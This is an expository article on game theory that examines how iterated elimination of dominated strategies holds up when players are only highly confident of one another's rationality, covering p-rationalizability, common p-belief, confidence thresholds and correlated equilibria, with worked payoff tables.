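# Iterated elimination of dominated strategies when players are only highly confident that others are rational

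## What is iterated elimination of dominated strategies, and where does belief in others' rationality enter?

Iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies is a game theory method for predicting what people will choose when each person's outcome also depends on what the others choose. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the others do. A sensible person does not pick such a strategy, so an analyst can cross it off. Other strategies may then be dominated in the smaller game that remains, and the analyst crosses those off too. This continues until there are no dominated strategies left. The method predicts that people will choose from the strategies that survive.

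The first round of elimination requires only that each player is rational. Later rounds also assume that players disregard the strategies already eliminated, which a player has reason to do only if she trusts the others not to choose them. The usual assumption is common knowledge of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Few real players are in that position. A weaker assumption is that each player thinks it very likely that the others are rational, but it is not obvious how much of the prediction then still holds.

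The question belongs to epistemic game theory, which studies how players' beliefs and rationality affect their choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), the field developed in the 1980s in response to a programme that tried to identify the "right" solutions of games, often through intuitive judgments about what rational play looks like. Epistemic game theorists wanted to write down the assumptions behind those judgments and see what followed from them.

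### Best replies and dominance

A finite game consists of finitely many players, a finite set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The players choose without seeing one another's choices. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's strategies, such as heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4. Theorists disagree about whether people randomise this way. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, assume that players always choose a single strategy and that the probabilities describe other people's uncertainty about the choice. The dispute matters little here, because we use mixed strategies mainly to compare with unmixed ones.

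A player's belief is a probability distribution over what her opponents will do. A strategy is a best reply to a belief if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff under that belief, and a player is rational if her strategy is a best reply to her belief. She can be rational even if her belief is absurd, because the definition only requires her to act on it correctly.

One strategy strictly dominates another if it pays more against every combination of strategies the opponents could choose. The dominating strategy may be mixed, which matters more than one might expect. Suppose a player chooses among X, Y and Z, her opponent chooses left or right, and her payoffs are these:

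| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 1 |

Neither X nor Y dominates Z, since each gives a lower payoff than Z against one of the opponent's moves. But tossing a fair coin to choose between X and Y gives an average payoff of 1.5 against either move, so this mixture strictly dominates Z, which gives only 1. If Z gave 2 instead, it would still never be the best choice against a known move. It would, however, be the best reply to a fifty-fifty belief, under which X and Y each give 1.5 on average, so no mixture would dominate it.

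The example follows a general rule. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) shows that in a finite game, a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when no belief makes it a best reply. The strategies a rational player would never choose are therefore the strictly dominated ones. If a mixture gives a higher payoff than a strategy in every case, it also gives a higher average payoff under any belief, so the dominated strategy is never a best reply. The converse follows from the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, which implies that if the strategy can be improved on under every belief, then a single mixture improves on it under all of them. A later note, *Equivalence between best responses and undominated*, extends the rule to compact strategy sets, such as all the prices between two limits.

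### A game that takes two rounds

A small game shows most of the mechanics. *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, 2001) reports an experiment that used it, and *Bounded Rationality and Correlated Equilibria* (Germano and Zuazo-Garin, 2015) reprints the payoffs. The row player chooses T or B, and the column player chooses L or R. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

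| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 75, 51 | 42, 27 |
| B | 48, 80 | 89, 68 |

L strictly dominates R for column. If row plays T, L pays him 51 and R pays 27; if row plays B, L pays 80 and R pays 68. R is therefore eliminated. Neither of row's strategies is dominated at first, because T is better for her by 27 points if column plays L, and B is better by 47 points if column plays R. Once R is eliminated, T pays her 75 and B pays 48, so B is eliminated too. This leaves TL, which pays row 75 and column 51. Both players would prefer BR, which pays 89 and 68, but column would never stay there because he gets 80 by switching to L.

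The two rounds require different assumptions. Removing R requires only that column is rational, because L gives him a higher payoff whatever he believes about row. Removing B requires that row is rational and that she believes column is rational. Without that belief, she has no reason to rule out R, and if she thought R likely, she would be right to choose B.

Longer eliminations need beliefs about beliefs. Another game from the same experiment takes three rounds. Row now has three strategies, and the table lists the two players' payoffs separately:

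| | Row's payoff against L | Row's payoff against R | Column's payoff from L | Column's payoff from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 53 | 24 | 86 | 19 |
| M | 79 | 42 | 57 | 73 |
| B | 28 | 71 | 23 | 50 |

M strictly dominates T, so a rational row player avoids T. If column fears that row will play T, he has good reason to play L, which would give him 86, compared with 19 from R. If he believes row is rational, he can rule out T, and R is better for him than L against both M and B. Row should then choose B, which gives her 71 against R, compared with 42 from M. To reach this choice, she must believe that column is rational and that he believes she is rational. If she doubts that he believes this, she may expect him to play L, in which case M is her best choice.

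So one round uses no belief in anyone's rationality, two rounds use one order of it, and three rounds use two. In general, an elimination that takes k rounds uses at most k − 1 orders of belief in rationality. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, sketch the same argument for any number of rounds. Rational players choose only strategies that survive round one. Rational players who are sure that the others will do this respond only to strategies that survived round one, so their own choices survive round two. Each further order of belief justifies one more round.

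Believing that someone is rational means believing that what they do fits what they think. Dekel and Siniscalchi illustrate this with two players who each name heads or tails and want to name the same side. Suppose Player 1 thinks Player 2 is equally likely to name heads or tails, and equally likely to expect heads or tails from her. These odds don't determine whether she thinks he is rational. She may think that he names whatever he expects her to name, which is rational, or that he always names the opposite, which is not. Strict dominance avoids this complication in the two-round game, because R is a mistake for column whatever he thinks, and row can rule it out without any theory of his beliefs.

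### Common knowledge of rationality

The two-round game needs one order of belief, and the three-round game needs two. To cover every finite game, theorists assume all the orders together, which is called common knowledge of rationality. Knowledge is stronger than belief, because what a person knows must be true. Dekel and Gul use "certainty" for belief with probability 1, which can be wrong, and they remark that a player can know her own strategy but can at most be certain of an opponent's. Certainty is enough for the elimination argument.

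Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984) worked out what this assumption implies, and both arrived at the idea of a rationalizable strategy. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the opponents' strategies, where that belief gives weight only to strategies the opponents could justify in the same way, and so on. Asheim and Dufwenberg note that players who meet the assumption choose strategies that survive iterated elimination. They add that a rationalizable strategy can still be weakly dominated, meaning that some alternative is never worse and sometimes better.

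The converse also holds. Dekel and Gul note that for any finite game, one can describe beliefs under which rationality is common certainty and every surviving strategy is played in some state of the world. Common certainty of rationality therefore rules out no strategies beyond those that elimination removes. As Bernheim argued, no one can reject a rationalizable strategy on grounds of rationality alone.

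Sometimes many strategies survive elimination. In a coordination game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Each gets 1 if they land on up-left or down-right, and nothing otherwise. No strategy dominates any other, so all of them survive, and up-right remains possible even though it gives both players nothing. Ann may play up because she expects left, while Bob plays right because he expects down. Both are rational, and each can be certain that the other is, but each is wrong about what the other will do. Up-right is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination in which each strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. Common knowledge of rationality limits what players may expect of each other but does not make their expectations correct. Elimination gives a precise prediction only when it leaves one combination,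 as in the two-round game.

With more than one opponent, we must also decide whether a player may believe that her opponents' choices are correlated. Suppose Carol watches two people each pick heads or tails, and both are indifferent between the two. She can take 4 for certain or choose one of three bets, which pay 10 if both pick heads, 10 if both pick tails, or 5 if the two match. If she believes there is a 50% chance that both pick heads and a 50% chance that both pick tails, the matching bet is worth 5 to her, the same as either of the other bets and more than the certain 4.

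Now suppose Carol must treat the two picks as independent. The matching bet is always worth the average of the two 10-point bets, so it can be a best reply only when "both heads" and "both tails" are equally likely. If one person picks heads with probability q, the other must then pick heads with probability 1 − q, so the chance of a match is 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. The matching bet is then worth at most 2.5, and Carol should take the 4. The matching bet is therefore never a best reply to an independent belief, although it was a best reply to a correlated one.

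*The Bayesian Foundation of Solution Concepts of Games* (1988) derives the independent version of rationalizability from rationality and common certainty of rationality. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (1987) connects the correlated version to equilibria in which players may have different prior beliefs. A strategy is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best response to any belief, where beliefs include all joint distributions over the opponents' strategies. The strategies that survive iterated elimination are therefore the correlated rationalizable ones. Carol's beliefs about her opponents can be correlated even if she doesn't think they conspire. For example, she may think that they went to the same school. The two versions are equivalent when there are only two players.

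### Replacing certainty with probability p

Weakening certainty requires a way to express that players are nearly sure of something, nearly sure that the others are nearly sure of it, and so on. Monderer and Samet (1989) provided one in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. They developed it for uncertainty about payoffs, and later authors applied it to rationality.

The model has a set of possible states of the world, each with a probability. Each player's information narrows the possibilities to a cell of states that she cannot tell apart. An event is a set of states. A player p-believes an event at a state if, given her information there, she assigns it probability at least p. An event is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

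An example from Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, has six equally likely states, numbered 1 to 6. Player 1 can tell apart the cells {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}. Player 2 can tell apart only {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. Consider the event E = {1, 2, 3} and set p at 0.6. Player 1 0.6-believes E in states 1, 2 and 3. Player 2 0.6-believes it in states 1, 3 and 4, where he gives it probability 2/3. (In state 4 he is mistaken, which p-belief allows.) Both therefore 0.6-believe E in states 1 and 3. But in state 1 Player 1 cannot rule out state 2, so she gives only probability 1/2 to the event that both believe E, and state 1 drops out at the next step. That leaves state 3, to which Player 2 gives only 1/3, and the chain breaks. At p = 0.5 the same steps never lose a state:

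| States in which the step holds | p = 0.6 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both p-believe E | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Both p-believe that both p-believe E | 3 | 1, 3 |
| The same, one step further | none | 1, 3 |

Common p-belief can be verified without checking infinitely many steps. An event is p-evident, or self-evident at level p, if everyone p-believes it whenever it is true. E is common p-belief at a state exactly when that state belongs to some p-evident event at every state of which everyone p-believes E. In the example at p = 0.5, {1, 3} is such an event, because in both of its states each player gives {1, 3} probability at least one half and 0.5-believes E.

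Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, prove that the two definitions agree, in a setting more general than the original one. Suppose F is p-evident and everyone p-believes E in every state of F. Then in every state of F everyone p-believes F, and therefore p-believes that everyone p-believes E. Repeating the argument gives all the higher orders of belief. For the converse, let F be the event that E is common p-belief. The successive steps hold in smaller and smaller sets of states, as in the table, and a player who gives each of these sets probability at least p also gives their intersection probability at least p. So F is p-evident. When p = 1 and every state has positive probability, common p-belief is the same as ordinary common knowledge.

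When p is below 1, a player can believe each of two things with probability p without believing with probability p that both are true. For example, a player who is 90% sure that one opponent is rational and 90% sure that another is may be only 80% sure that both are. Mutual p-belief in opponents' rationality therefore means that each player gives probability at least p to all her opponents being rational together. The same distinction matters in state 3 of Morris's example, with p = 0.6. Player 1 believes that Player 2 believes E, believes that Player 2 believes that Player 1 believes E, and so on without end, and the same holds starting from Player 2. E is still not common 0.6-belief, because that requires each player to be confident at every step about what both players believe together.

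The two-round game requires only row's p-belief that column is rational. Suppose she is 90% sure. A rational column player chooses L, so she gives L a probability of at least 0.9. But a column player who is not rational might do anything, including play R, and against R her strategy B gives her 89 while T gives her 42. B was deleted because column would never play R. If column may now play R one time in ten, is T still row's best reply, and how likely are they to end up at TL?

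## How confident must players be for eliminated strategies to stay eliminated?

In the two-round game, T remains row's best reply if she is 90% sure that column is rational. In the worst case for T, column always plays R when he is irrational, so she faces R with probability 0.1. Her average payoff is then 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 42 = 71.7 from T and 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 89 = 52.1 from B. At 60% confidence, the same worst case gives her 61.8 from T and 64.4 from B, so B is better in that case. Some confidence level between 60% and 90% is the threshold above which B is never a best reply, whatever row expects of an irrational opponent.

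*On p-rationalizability and approximate common certainty of rationality* (Hu, 2007) studies a version of iterated elimination that finds such levels in any game. It works like the ordinary procedure, except that players may have some doubt that their opponents will avoid the strategies already eliminated.

### Elimination with room for doubt

The analyst fixes a confidence level p and starts with every strategy of every player. In each round, a strategy stays if it is a best reply to some belief that gives probability at least p to the opponents' remaining strategies. The belief may assign the other 1 − p to any strategies, including those removed in earlier rounds. The procedure stops when a round removes nothing, and the strategies left are the p-rationalizable ones. With several opponents, the belief must give probability at least p to the event that every opponent plays a remaining strategy.

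The first round removes exactly the strictly dominated strategies, whatever p is, because every strategy still remains and so any belief qualifies. Later rounds match ordinary elimination when p = 1 and remove nothing when p = 0, since players may then believe anything. Lowering p allows more beliefs, so it can add strategies to the final list but never remove any.

Hu shows that if rationality is common p-belief, players choose p-rationalizable strategies. To prove this for a finite game and positive p, let F be the set of states in which rationality is common p-belief. F is p-evident, so in each of its states every player gives F probability at least p. Every player is also rational in F. A player knows her own strategy and beliefs, so she knows whether she is rational. If she were not, she would give probability zero to everyone's being rational, but in F she gives it probability at least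 p.

The strategies that players choose in F are never eliminated. Each is a best reply to a belief that gives F probability at least p, and therefore gives at least p to the opponents' strategies chosen in F. None of these strategies can be the first eliminated, because until then all the others remain, and the belief that supports it still gives at least p to the opponents' remaining strategies.

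Every p-rationalizable strategy can also be played by rational players whose rationality is common p-belief. Each such strategy is a best response to some belief that gives probability at least p to opponents who choose their own p-rationalizable strategies in the same way, and the rest to opponents who play something else for no good reason. When players who hold such beliefs and play such strategies meet, they are all rational, and their rationality is common p-belief. Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, prove the equivalence between p-rationalizable strategies and common p-belief in rationality in a setting where payoffs may also be uncertain, and credit Hu with the case of known payoffs. At p = 1, it becomes the equivalence between rationalizable strategies and common belief in rationality,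 which *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) calls the fundamental theorem of the field.

### A test for one round

The definition refers to all beliefs of a certain kind, and there are infinitely many of them. A simpler test needs only the payoffs. Take a strategy a and a possible replacement σ, which may be mixed. For each combination of the opponents' strategies, let d be the player's gain from playing σ instead of a. It is negative where σ does worse. The round removes a exactly when some σ satisfies

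p × (smallest d over the opponents' remaining strategies) + (1 − p) × (smallest d over all their strategies) > 0.

To see why, we can describe the player's belief as a two-stage lottery. With probability p, the opponents choose from their remaining strategies, and otherwise they may choose any strategy. Every belief that the procedure allows has this form, including one that gives the remaining strategies more than p, because the unrestricted choice can also be a remaining strategy. Under any such belief, the expected payoff of σ minus that of a is at least the left side of the inequality. If the left side is positive, σ is better than a under every allowed belief, so the procedure eliminates a.

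For the converse, suppose a is not a best reply to any allowed belief. Different beliefs might call for different replacements, but the test requires a single σ that beats a against all of them. To find one, we define a new game in which the opponents choose a pair of strategies, the first from those remaining and the second from all their strategies. The player's payoff is the average of her payoffs against the two, with weights p and 1 − p. Beliefs about these pairs correspond to the allowed beliefs in the original game, so a is never a best reply in the new game either. Pearce showed that such a strategy is strictly dominated, so some σ beats a against every pair. This includes the pair in which each strategy is the one that makes σ's gain over a smallest. The gain against that pair is the left side of the inequality, so the inequality holds.

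Often a rougher version is enough. Suppose σ gains at least δ against the remaining strategies, where δ is positive, and loses at most ℓ against any others. Then a goes if pδ is greater than (1 − p)ℓ, which means

p > ℓ/(ℓ + δ).

The odds p/(1 − p) must exceed ℓ/δ. A player who is 90% sure has odds of nine to one, so she can safely switch to a replacement whose possible loss is less than nine times its gain. Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, so the units of the payoffs do not.

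A replacement with a lower payoff may remove a at a lower p. If σ gains 10 and risks losing 40, it removes a only when p is above 0.8. Another replacement that gains 1 and risks losing 1 removes a whenever p is above 0.5.

Sometimes only a mixture will do. The game below takes the earlier example of X, Y and Z and adds a third move for the opponent, "out", which a previous round has removed:

| | Left | Right | Out |
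|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Neither X nor Y alone is enough to eliminate Z at any level of confidence, because each does worse than Z against a move the opponent may still make. Mixing them equally gains 0.5 over Z against left and right, and loses 4 against out. Z is therefore eliminated when p is above 4/4.5, or about 0.89. Unequal weights don't help, because they reduce the gain against left or right and leave the loss at 4. The equal mix dominates Z if the player is certain that the opponent avoids out, but a chance of out of about 11% is enough to make Z worth considering.

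### The thresholds of two small games

In the two-round game, column has only L left after the first round. Switching from B to T gains row 27 if column plays L and loses her 47 if column plays R. B is eliminated when 27p > 47(1 − p), so p must exceed 47/74, or about 0.635. At exactly 47/74, B survives because it ties with T under row's most pessimistic belief.

This figure is the game's threshold, the confidence level above which the p-rationalizable strategies are exactly those that survive ordinary elimination. Below it, row may still have good reason to play T. If she is 60% sure that column is rational and thinks an irrational column player would toss a coin, she gives L an 80% probability, and her expected payoff is 68.4 from T and 56.2 from B. But an analyst who knows only that row is 60% sure can't rule B out, because row may think an irrational column player is less likely to play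 L.

The three-round game, in which row chooses among T, M and B, requires more confidence. M strictly dominates T, so T is eliminated at any p. For column, switching from L to R gains 16 if row plays M (73 instead of 57) and 27 if she plays B (50 instead of 23), but loses 67 if she plays T (19 instead of 86). The smaller gain determines the threshold, so L is eliminated only if 16p is greater than 67(1 − p). Once L is eliminated, switching from M to B gains row 29 if column plays R (71 instead of 42) but loses her 51 if he plays L (28 instead of 79).

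| Round | Strategy removed | Replacement | Smallest gain against remaining strategies | Largest possible loss | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | M | 18 | none | none |
| 2 | L | R | 16 | 67 | above 67/83 ≈ 0.807 |
| 3 | M | B | 29 | 51 | above 51/80 ≈ 0.638 |

The threshold is therefore 67/83. If p is lower, L stays, and M is a best reply to L. A confidence of 0.7 would be enough for the third round, but the procedure stops before reaching it.

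Ordinary elimination can fail when confidence is just below the threshold. Suppose column thinks row will play M with probability 0.8 and T, which would be irrational for her, with probability 0.2. L then pays him 62.8 on average and R pays 62.2, so he plays L. Suppose row knows all this. She is certain that column is rational and will play L, so she plays M, which pays her 79. Both players are rational, and their rationality is common 0.8-belief, yet they end up at ML, while ordinary elimination predicts BR. Row has no doubts of her own, but she abandons B because column's doubt about her leads him to play L.

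At a confidence of 0.81, column expects 62.5 from L and 62.7 from R under the same pessimistic belief, so he switches to R. Row needs less confidence than this. She plays B if she is more than 0.638 sure that column is both rational and trusting enough of her to play R.

### Every finite game has a threshold below 1

Neither game requires certainty, and no finite game does. Each strategy a that ordinary elimination removes has a replacement that does better against everything the opponents have left at that stage. Because the opponents have finitely many strategies, the replacement's smallest gain over a in those cases, δ, is positive, and its largest loss against the opponents' other strategies, ℓ, is finite. The ratio ℓ/(ℓ + δ) is therefore below 1. Ordinary elimination removes finitely many strategies, so the largest of these ratios, p̄, is also below 1.

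For any p above p̄, the procedure keeps the same strategies as ordinary elimination in every round. Both start with the same set, and if the sets still match after some number of rounds, they also match after the next. Each strategy that ordinary elimination removes in that round fails the test at p, because p exceeds that strategy's ratio. Each strategy that ordinary elimination keeps is a best reply to a belief that gives the remaining strategies probability 1, which is at least p, so it stays here too. Germano and Zuazo-Garin use a similar argument for a different model of imperfect rationality, raising the required confidence at each round where necessary. When strategy sets are infinite, there may be no smallest gain, and Hu proves only that the p-rationalizable strategies come close to the rationalizable ones as p approaches 1.

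The proof also gives a quick estimate of how high p must be. Let D be the largest difference between any two payoffs of the same player, and let δ now be the smallest gain in any round after the first. No loss can exceed D, so any p above D/(D + δ) is enough. This gives 53/80, or about 0.66, in the two-round game, where the exact threshold is 0.635. In the three-round game it gives 67/83, which is the exact threshold. *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (2019) uses the same expression in a model where players form beliefs about payoffs from data. The paper bounds the chance that a given strategy stays rationalizable. The bound applies when the players' shared confidence exceeds D/(D + δ), where δ here is the margin by which the strategy is a best reply.

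No single level of confidence works for all games. Suppose BR in the two-round game paid row 890 instead of 89. Column's L would still dominate R, and T would still be row's best reply to L, so ordinary elimination would proceed the same way. But by playing T, row would now risk losing 848 to gain 27, so the confidence threshold would rise to 848/875, or about 0.97. With a payoff of 8,900, it would be about 0.997.

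The change leaves row's ranking of the four outcomes the same, since BR was already her favourite. Under certainty, the players' rankings are enough to solve this game. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) points out that elimination by mixed strategies also requires players to know how strongly the others prefer one outcome to another. When players doubt each other's rationality, they need that information in nearly every game. An analyst who knows the players' rankings but not the sizes of their payoffs can predict TL under common knowledge of rationality, but can't tell whether 90% confidence is enough.

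Above the threshold, the surviving strategies also form a closed group, meaning that every best reply to a belief that gives them probability p or more is also a surviving strategy. In *Epistemically Robust Strategy Subsets*, Asheim, Voorneveld and Weibull (2016) use a similar property to define robust sets of strategies, which contain all the best replies of players who believe, with sufficient probability, that the others hold similar beliefs and also play best replies. A robust set may be much smaller than the set of surviving strategies. In the coordination game between Ann and Bob, elimination removes nothing, but up and left form a closed group by themselves. Ann's only best reply is up if she is more than 50% sure that Bob will play left, and Bob's only best reply is left if he is more than 50% sure that Ann will play up.

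### Why doubt does not multiply from round to round

Long eliminations do not necessarily need far more confidence than short ones, although multiplying probabilities suggests that they do. In the three-round game, row plays B because column is rational and trusts her to be rational. If each of these has a probability of 0.85, their product is only 0.72. A ten-round game uses nine orders of belief, and 0.9 to the ninth power is 0.39. By this reasoning, even very confident players would soon have no idea what to expect.

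Under common p-belief, row gives probability 0.85 to a single event, in which column is rational and also trusts her. The remaining 15% covers everything that could go wrong, whether column is irrational, is rational but distrusts her, or trusts her but doubts that she trusts him.

The orders fit together this way because of a property of p-belief that Morris uses. If an event depends only on a player's own information, she p-believes it exactly when it is true, provided p is positive. Her own rationality is such an event, so she can p-believe that both players are rational only if she is rational and p-believes that the other is. Therefore, whenever both players p-believe that both are rational, both are. Likewise, whenever both p-believe that they both p-believe that both are rational, they both do p-believe it. Each higher-order event lies inside the one below, so a player who gives probability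 p to the higher-order event gives at least p to all the lower ones together.

In each round, we therefore compare the same p with that round's ratio of loss to gain. If p is high enough for the most demanding round, it is high enough for all of them, so a p of 0.6 is enough for a hundred rounds that each require 0.6.

The highest ratio from any round is an upper limit on the threshold, but the threshold may be lower. A strategy that survives one round can still be eliminated later, once the opponents have lost more of their strategies and the replacement's smallest gain has risen. In the three-round game, the highest ratio equals the threshold because each elimination has to wait for the one before it.

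The guarantee depends on the assumption about joint events. Suppose row is 81% sure that column is rational and, separately, 81% sure that he trusts her enough to play R if he is. She may then be only 62% sure that both are true. If she expects L in all other cases, her expected payoff is 56.1 from M and 54.7 from B, so she plays M even though 0.81 is above the threshold. The guarantee does not cover her because her beliefs fall short of common 0.81-belief. Hu's *General Rationalizability and Its Robustness for Strategic Form Games with Incomplete Information* (2004) and Germano and colleagues also allow a different level of confidence for each order of belief.

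Doubt accumulates across opponents. If a player faces ten people and thinks each is rational with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all ten are rational is only about 0.60. This is too low for either threshold above. In a large group, a player may have to be almost certain about each person to be fairly confident about all of them.

### Why the list of strategies changes in jumps

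As p falls from 1, the list of p-rationalizable strategies can only grow, and a finite game has only finitely many strategies to add. The list therefore changes at only a few values of p and stays the same between them. In the two-round game, the only change is that B comes back at p = 47/74. In the three-round game, L and M come back together at p = 67/83, because row has a reason to play M once L is back.

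Strategies can also return one at a time. Suppose column's payoff at TL is 40 instead of 86. He then has less to fear from T: playing R risks 21 to gain 16, so L goes when p is above 21/37, or about 0.57. Row's comparison of M and B stays as it was, and it now sets the threshold:

| Confidence p | Row's strategies | Column's strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.568 | M, B | L, R |
| Above 0.568, up to 0.638 | M, B | R |
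| Above 0.638 | B | R |

In the middle range, only column's choice is predictable. Column is confident enough to play R, but row is not confident enough to rely on column playing R.

At the exact level of confidence where a strategy returns, it ties with its replacement, so it is already on the list. This is why the table assigns each boundary to the longer list. Germano and colleagues prove more generally that a strategy off the list at one level of confidence is also off it at all levels close enough to that one. They also show that the list is continuous at full confidence. Since there are finitely many strategies, this means the list stays the same at all levels close enough to full confidence, which is another way of saying that the threshold is below 1.

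Between jumps, extra confidence does not change which strategies a rational player might choose. In the original three-round game, players who are 81% sure of each other and players who are 99% sure have the same list, B and R. They differ in how much probability they leave for someone to play a strategy not on the list.

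## How likely is play to land on the surviving strategies?

If row and column are both rational and each is 90% sure that the other is, they play TL in the two-round game. But players can be 90% sure of each other without being rational 90% of the time. Row could be confident that column is rational and be wrong every time they play. To calculate how likely play is to land on the surviving strategies, we need an assumption, usually a common prior, that connects what players believe about each other to what they do.

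### Beliefs with a common source

The model used to define p-belief has a set of states of the world. Each player's information partition divides these states into cells, and she cannot tell apart the states within a cell. Here, a state also specifies what every player chooses. A player knows her own choice, so it is the same throughout each of her cells. She starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the states. When she learns which cell she is in, she rules out the states outside it and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

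The players have a common prior if they all start from the same distribution. They can disagree later only because they have learned different things. Aumann (1987) used this model in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* to work out how rational players behave. Each state in the model includes the players' own choices. Aumann explains that the players are still free to choose, because the model takes the point of view of an outside observer who doesn't know what they will do. The prior is this observer's forecast, and we want the probability it gives to TL.

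A common prior makes beliefs correct on average. Row's confidence that column is rational, averaged over her cells in proportion to their probabilities, must equal the prior probability that he is rational. If that probability is 0.7, she can be 90% sure he is rational in some cells only if she is less than 70% sure in others. If she is at least 90% sure in every cell, he must be rational with probability at least 0.9.

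Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the common prior assumption controversial. Without it, all players could be certain that the others are rational even though none of them ever is.

### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann showed that if players have a common prior and are rational in every state, the resulting distribution of play is a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies in which a player who learns only her own part of the combination cannot gain, on average, by switching to another strategy. Every correlated equilibrium can also arise this way.

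Aumann illustrates the idea with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each cell lists the row driver's payoff first.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving gives her 4 on average and going straight gives 3.5, so she swerves. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Both obey, and each gets 5 on average. Aumann's result doesn't require a mediator, because whatever the players happen to know can coordinate their choices in the same way.

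In symbols, let π(a, s) be the probability that a player chooses a while her opponents choose the combination s, and let u be her payoff. For every strategy a and every alternative b, a correlated equilibrium requires

Σ π(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the opponents' combinations. To see why rational players satisfy this, take each cell in which the player chooses a. Given what she knows there, a is at least as good as b. Adding up these comparisons, weighted by the probabilities of the cells, gives the inequality.

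According to *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016), players choose rationalizable strategies if they have common knowledge of rationality. If they also have a common prior, the distribution of their choices is a correlated equilibrium. If their choices are also independent under that prior, the distribution is a Nash equilibrium.

Elimination removes nothing in the coordination game between Ann and Bob, and they may end up at up-right, where both get nothing. With a common prior, however, they fail to coordinate at most half the time. When Ann plays up, left must be at least as likely as right, so up-right is no more likely than up-left. Similarly, down-left is no more likely than down-right.

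Every correlated equilibrium can arise under common knowledge of rationality, so players never choose eliminated strategies in one. This can leave them worse off. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, discuss an example that they credit to Moulin and Vial:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Centre | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
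| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Elimination leaves only top-left, which gives each player 3. If a mediator could get the players to play top-left, centre-middle and bottom-right a third of the time each, both would average 4. But when the mediator tells the column player to play middle, the column player knows the row player is about to play centre, and can get 4 by playing left instead of 2 by obeying.

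### Leaving room for irrational play

Aumann assumes that players are rational in every state. Assuming instead that rationality is common p-belief in every state is no weaker. As the proof for p-rationalizable strategies showed, if p is positive, players are rational in any state where their rationality is common p-belief, so this assumption also makes them rational in every state.

*Approximate Knowledge of Rationality and Correlated Equilibria* (Germano and Zuazo-Garin, 2012) assumes that in every state, each player gives probability at least p to all of her opponents being rational. She need not be rational herself, and if she isn't, she may do anything the rules allow. A p-rational outcome is a distribution of play that can arise from a common prior under this assumption.

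The p-rational outcomes are the correlated equilibria when p = 1 and all distributions of play when p = 0. At any p below 1, some p-rational outcomes give positive probability to every combination of strategies, including those that use eliminated strategies. Since players may still choose eliminated strategies, we can ask how often they do.

### The doubled game

The definition of a p-rational outcome covers every possible set of states, partition and prior, so it would be hard to check directly. Germano and Zuazo-Garin found an easier test using the doubled game, a construction from Aumann and Dreze's *Rational Expectations in Games* (2008), a paper on what payoffs a rational player could expect. In the doubled game, each strategy appears twice, with the same payoffs. Germano and Zuazo-Garin treat one copy as chosen by a rational player and the other as chosen by an irrational player.

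A probability distribution over the doubled game must meet two kinds of condition. The incentive constraints are the inequalities for correlated equilibrium, but they apply only to rational copies. The p-belief constraints apply to both kinds of copy. For each copy c of each player's strategies, they require

P(she plays c and every opponent plays a rational copy) ≥ p × P(she plays c).

Even a player who is making a mistake must therefore think that her opponents are probably rational.

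Merging the two copies of each strategy turns such a distribution into a distribution of play in the original game. Germano and Zuazo-Garin prove that the distributions obtained in this way are exactly the p-rational outcomes. One direction starts with a model of states and a common prior. We label each choice according to whether the player is rational in that state, then add up the probabilities. The constraints hold because they hold in every cell. For the other direction, we treat each combination of copies as a state and let each player know only which copy she is playing. The incentive constraints make the players of rational copies rational, and the p-belief constraints give everyone the required confidence. (A player of an irrational copy may happen to be choosing well. The label only means that she doesn't have to.)

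All the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so a computer can check them quickly. A game with two strategies for each of two players has four incentive constraints and eight p-belief constraints.

Here is a distribution for the two-round game, with p = 0.9. All the copies missing from the table have probability zero.

| | L, rational copy | R, irrational copy |
|---|---|---|
| T, rational copy | 0.81 | 0.09 |
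| B, irrational copy | 0.09 | 0.01 |

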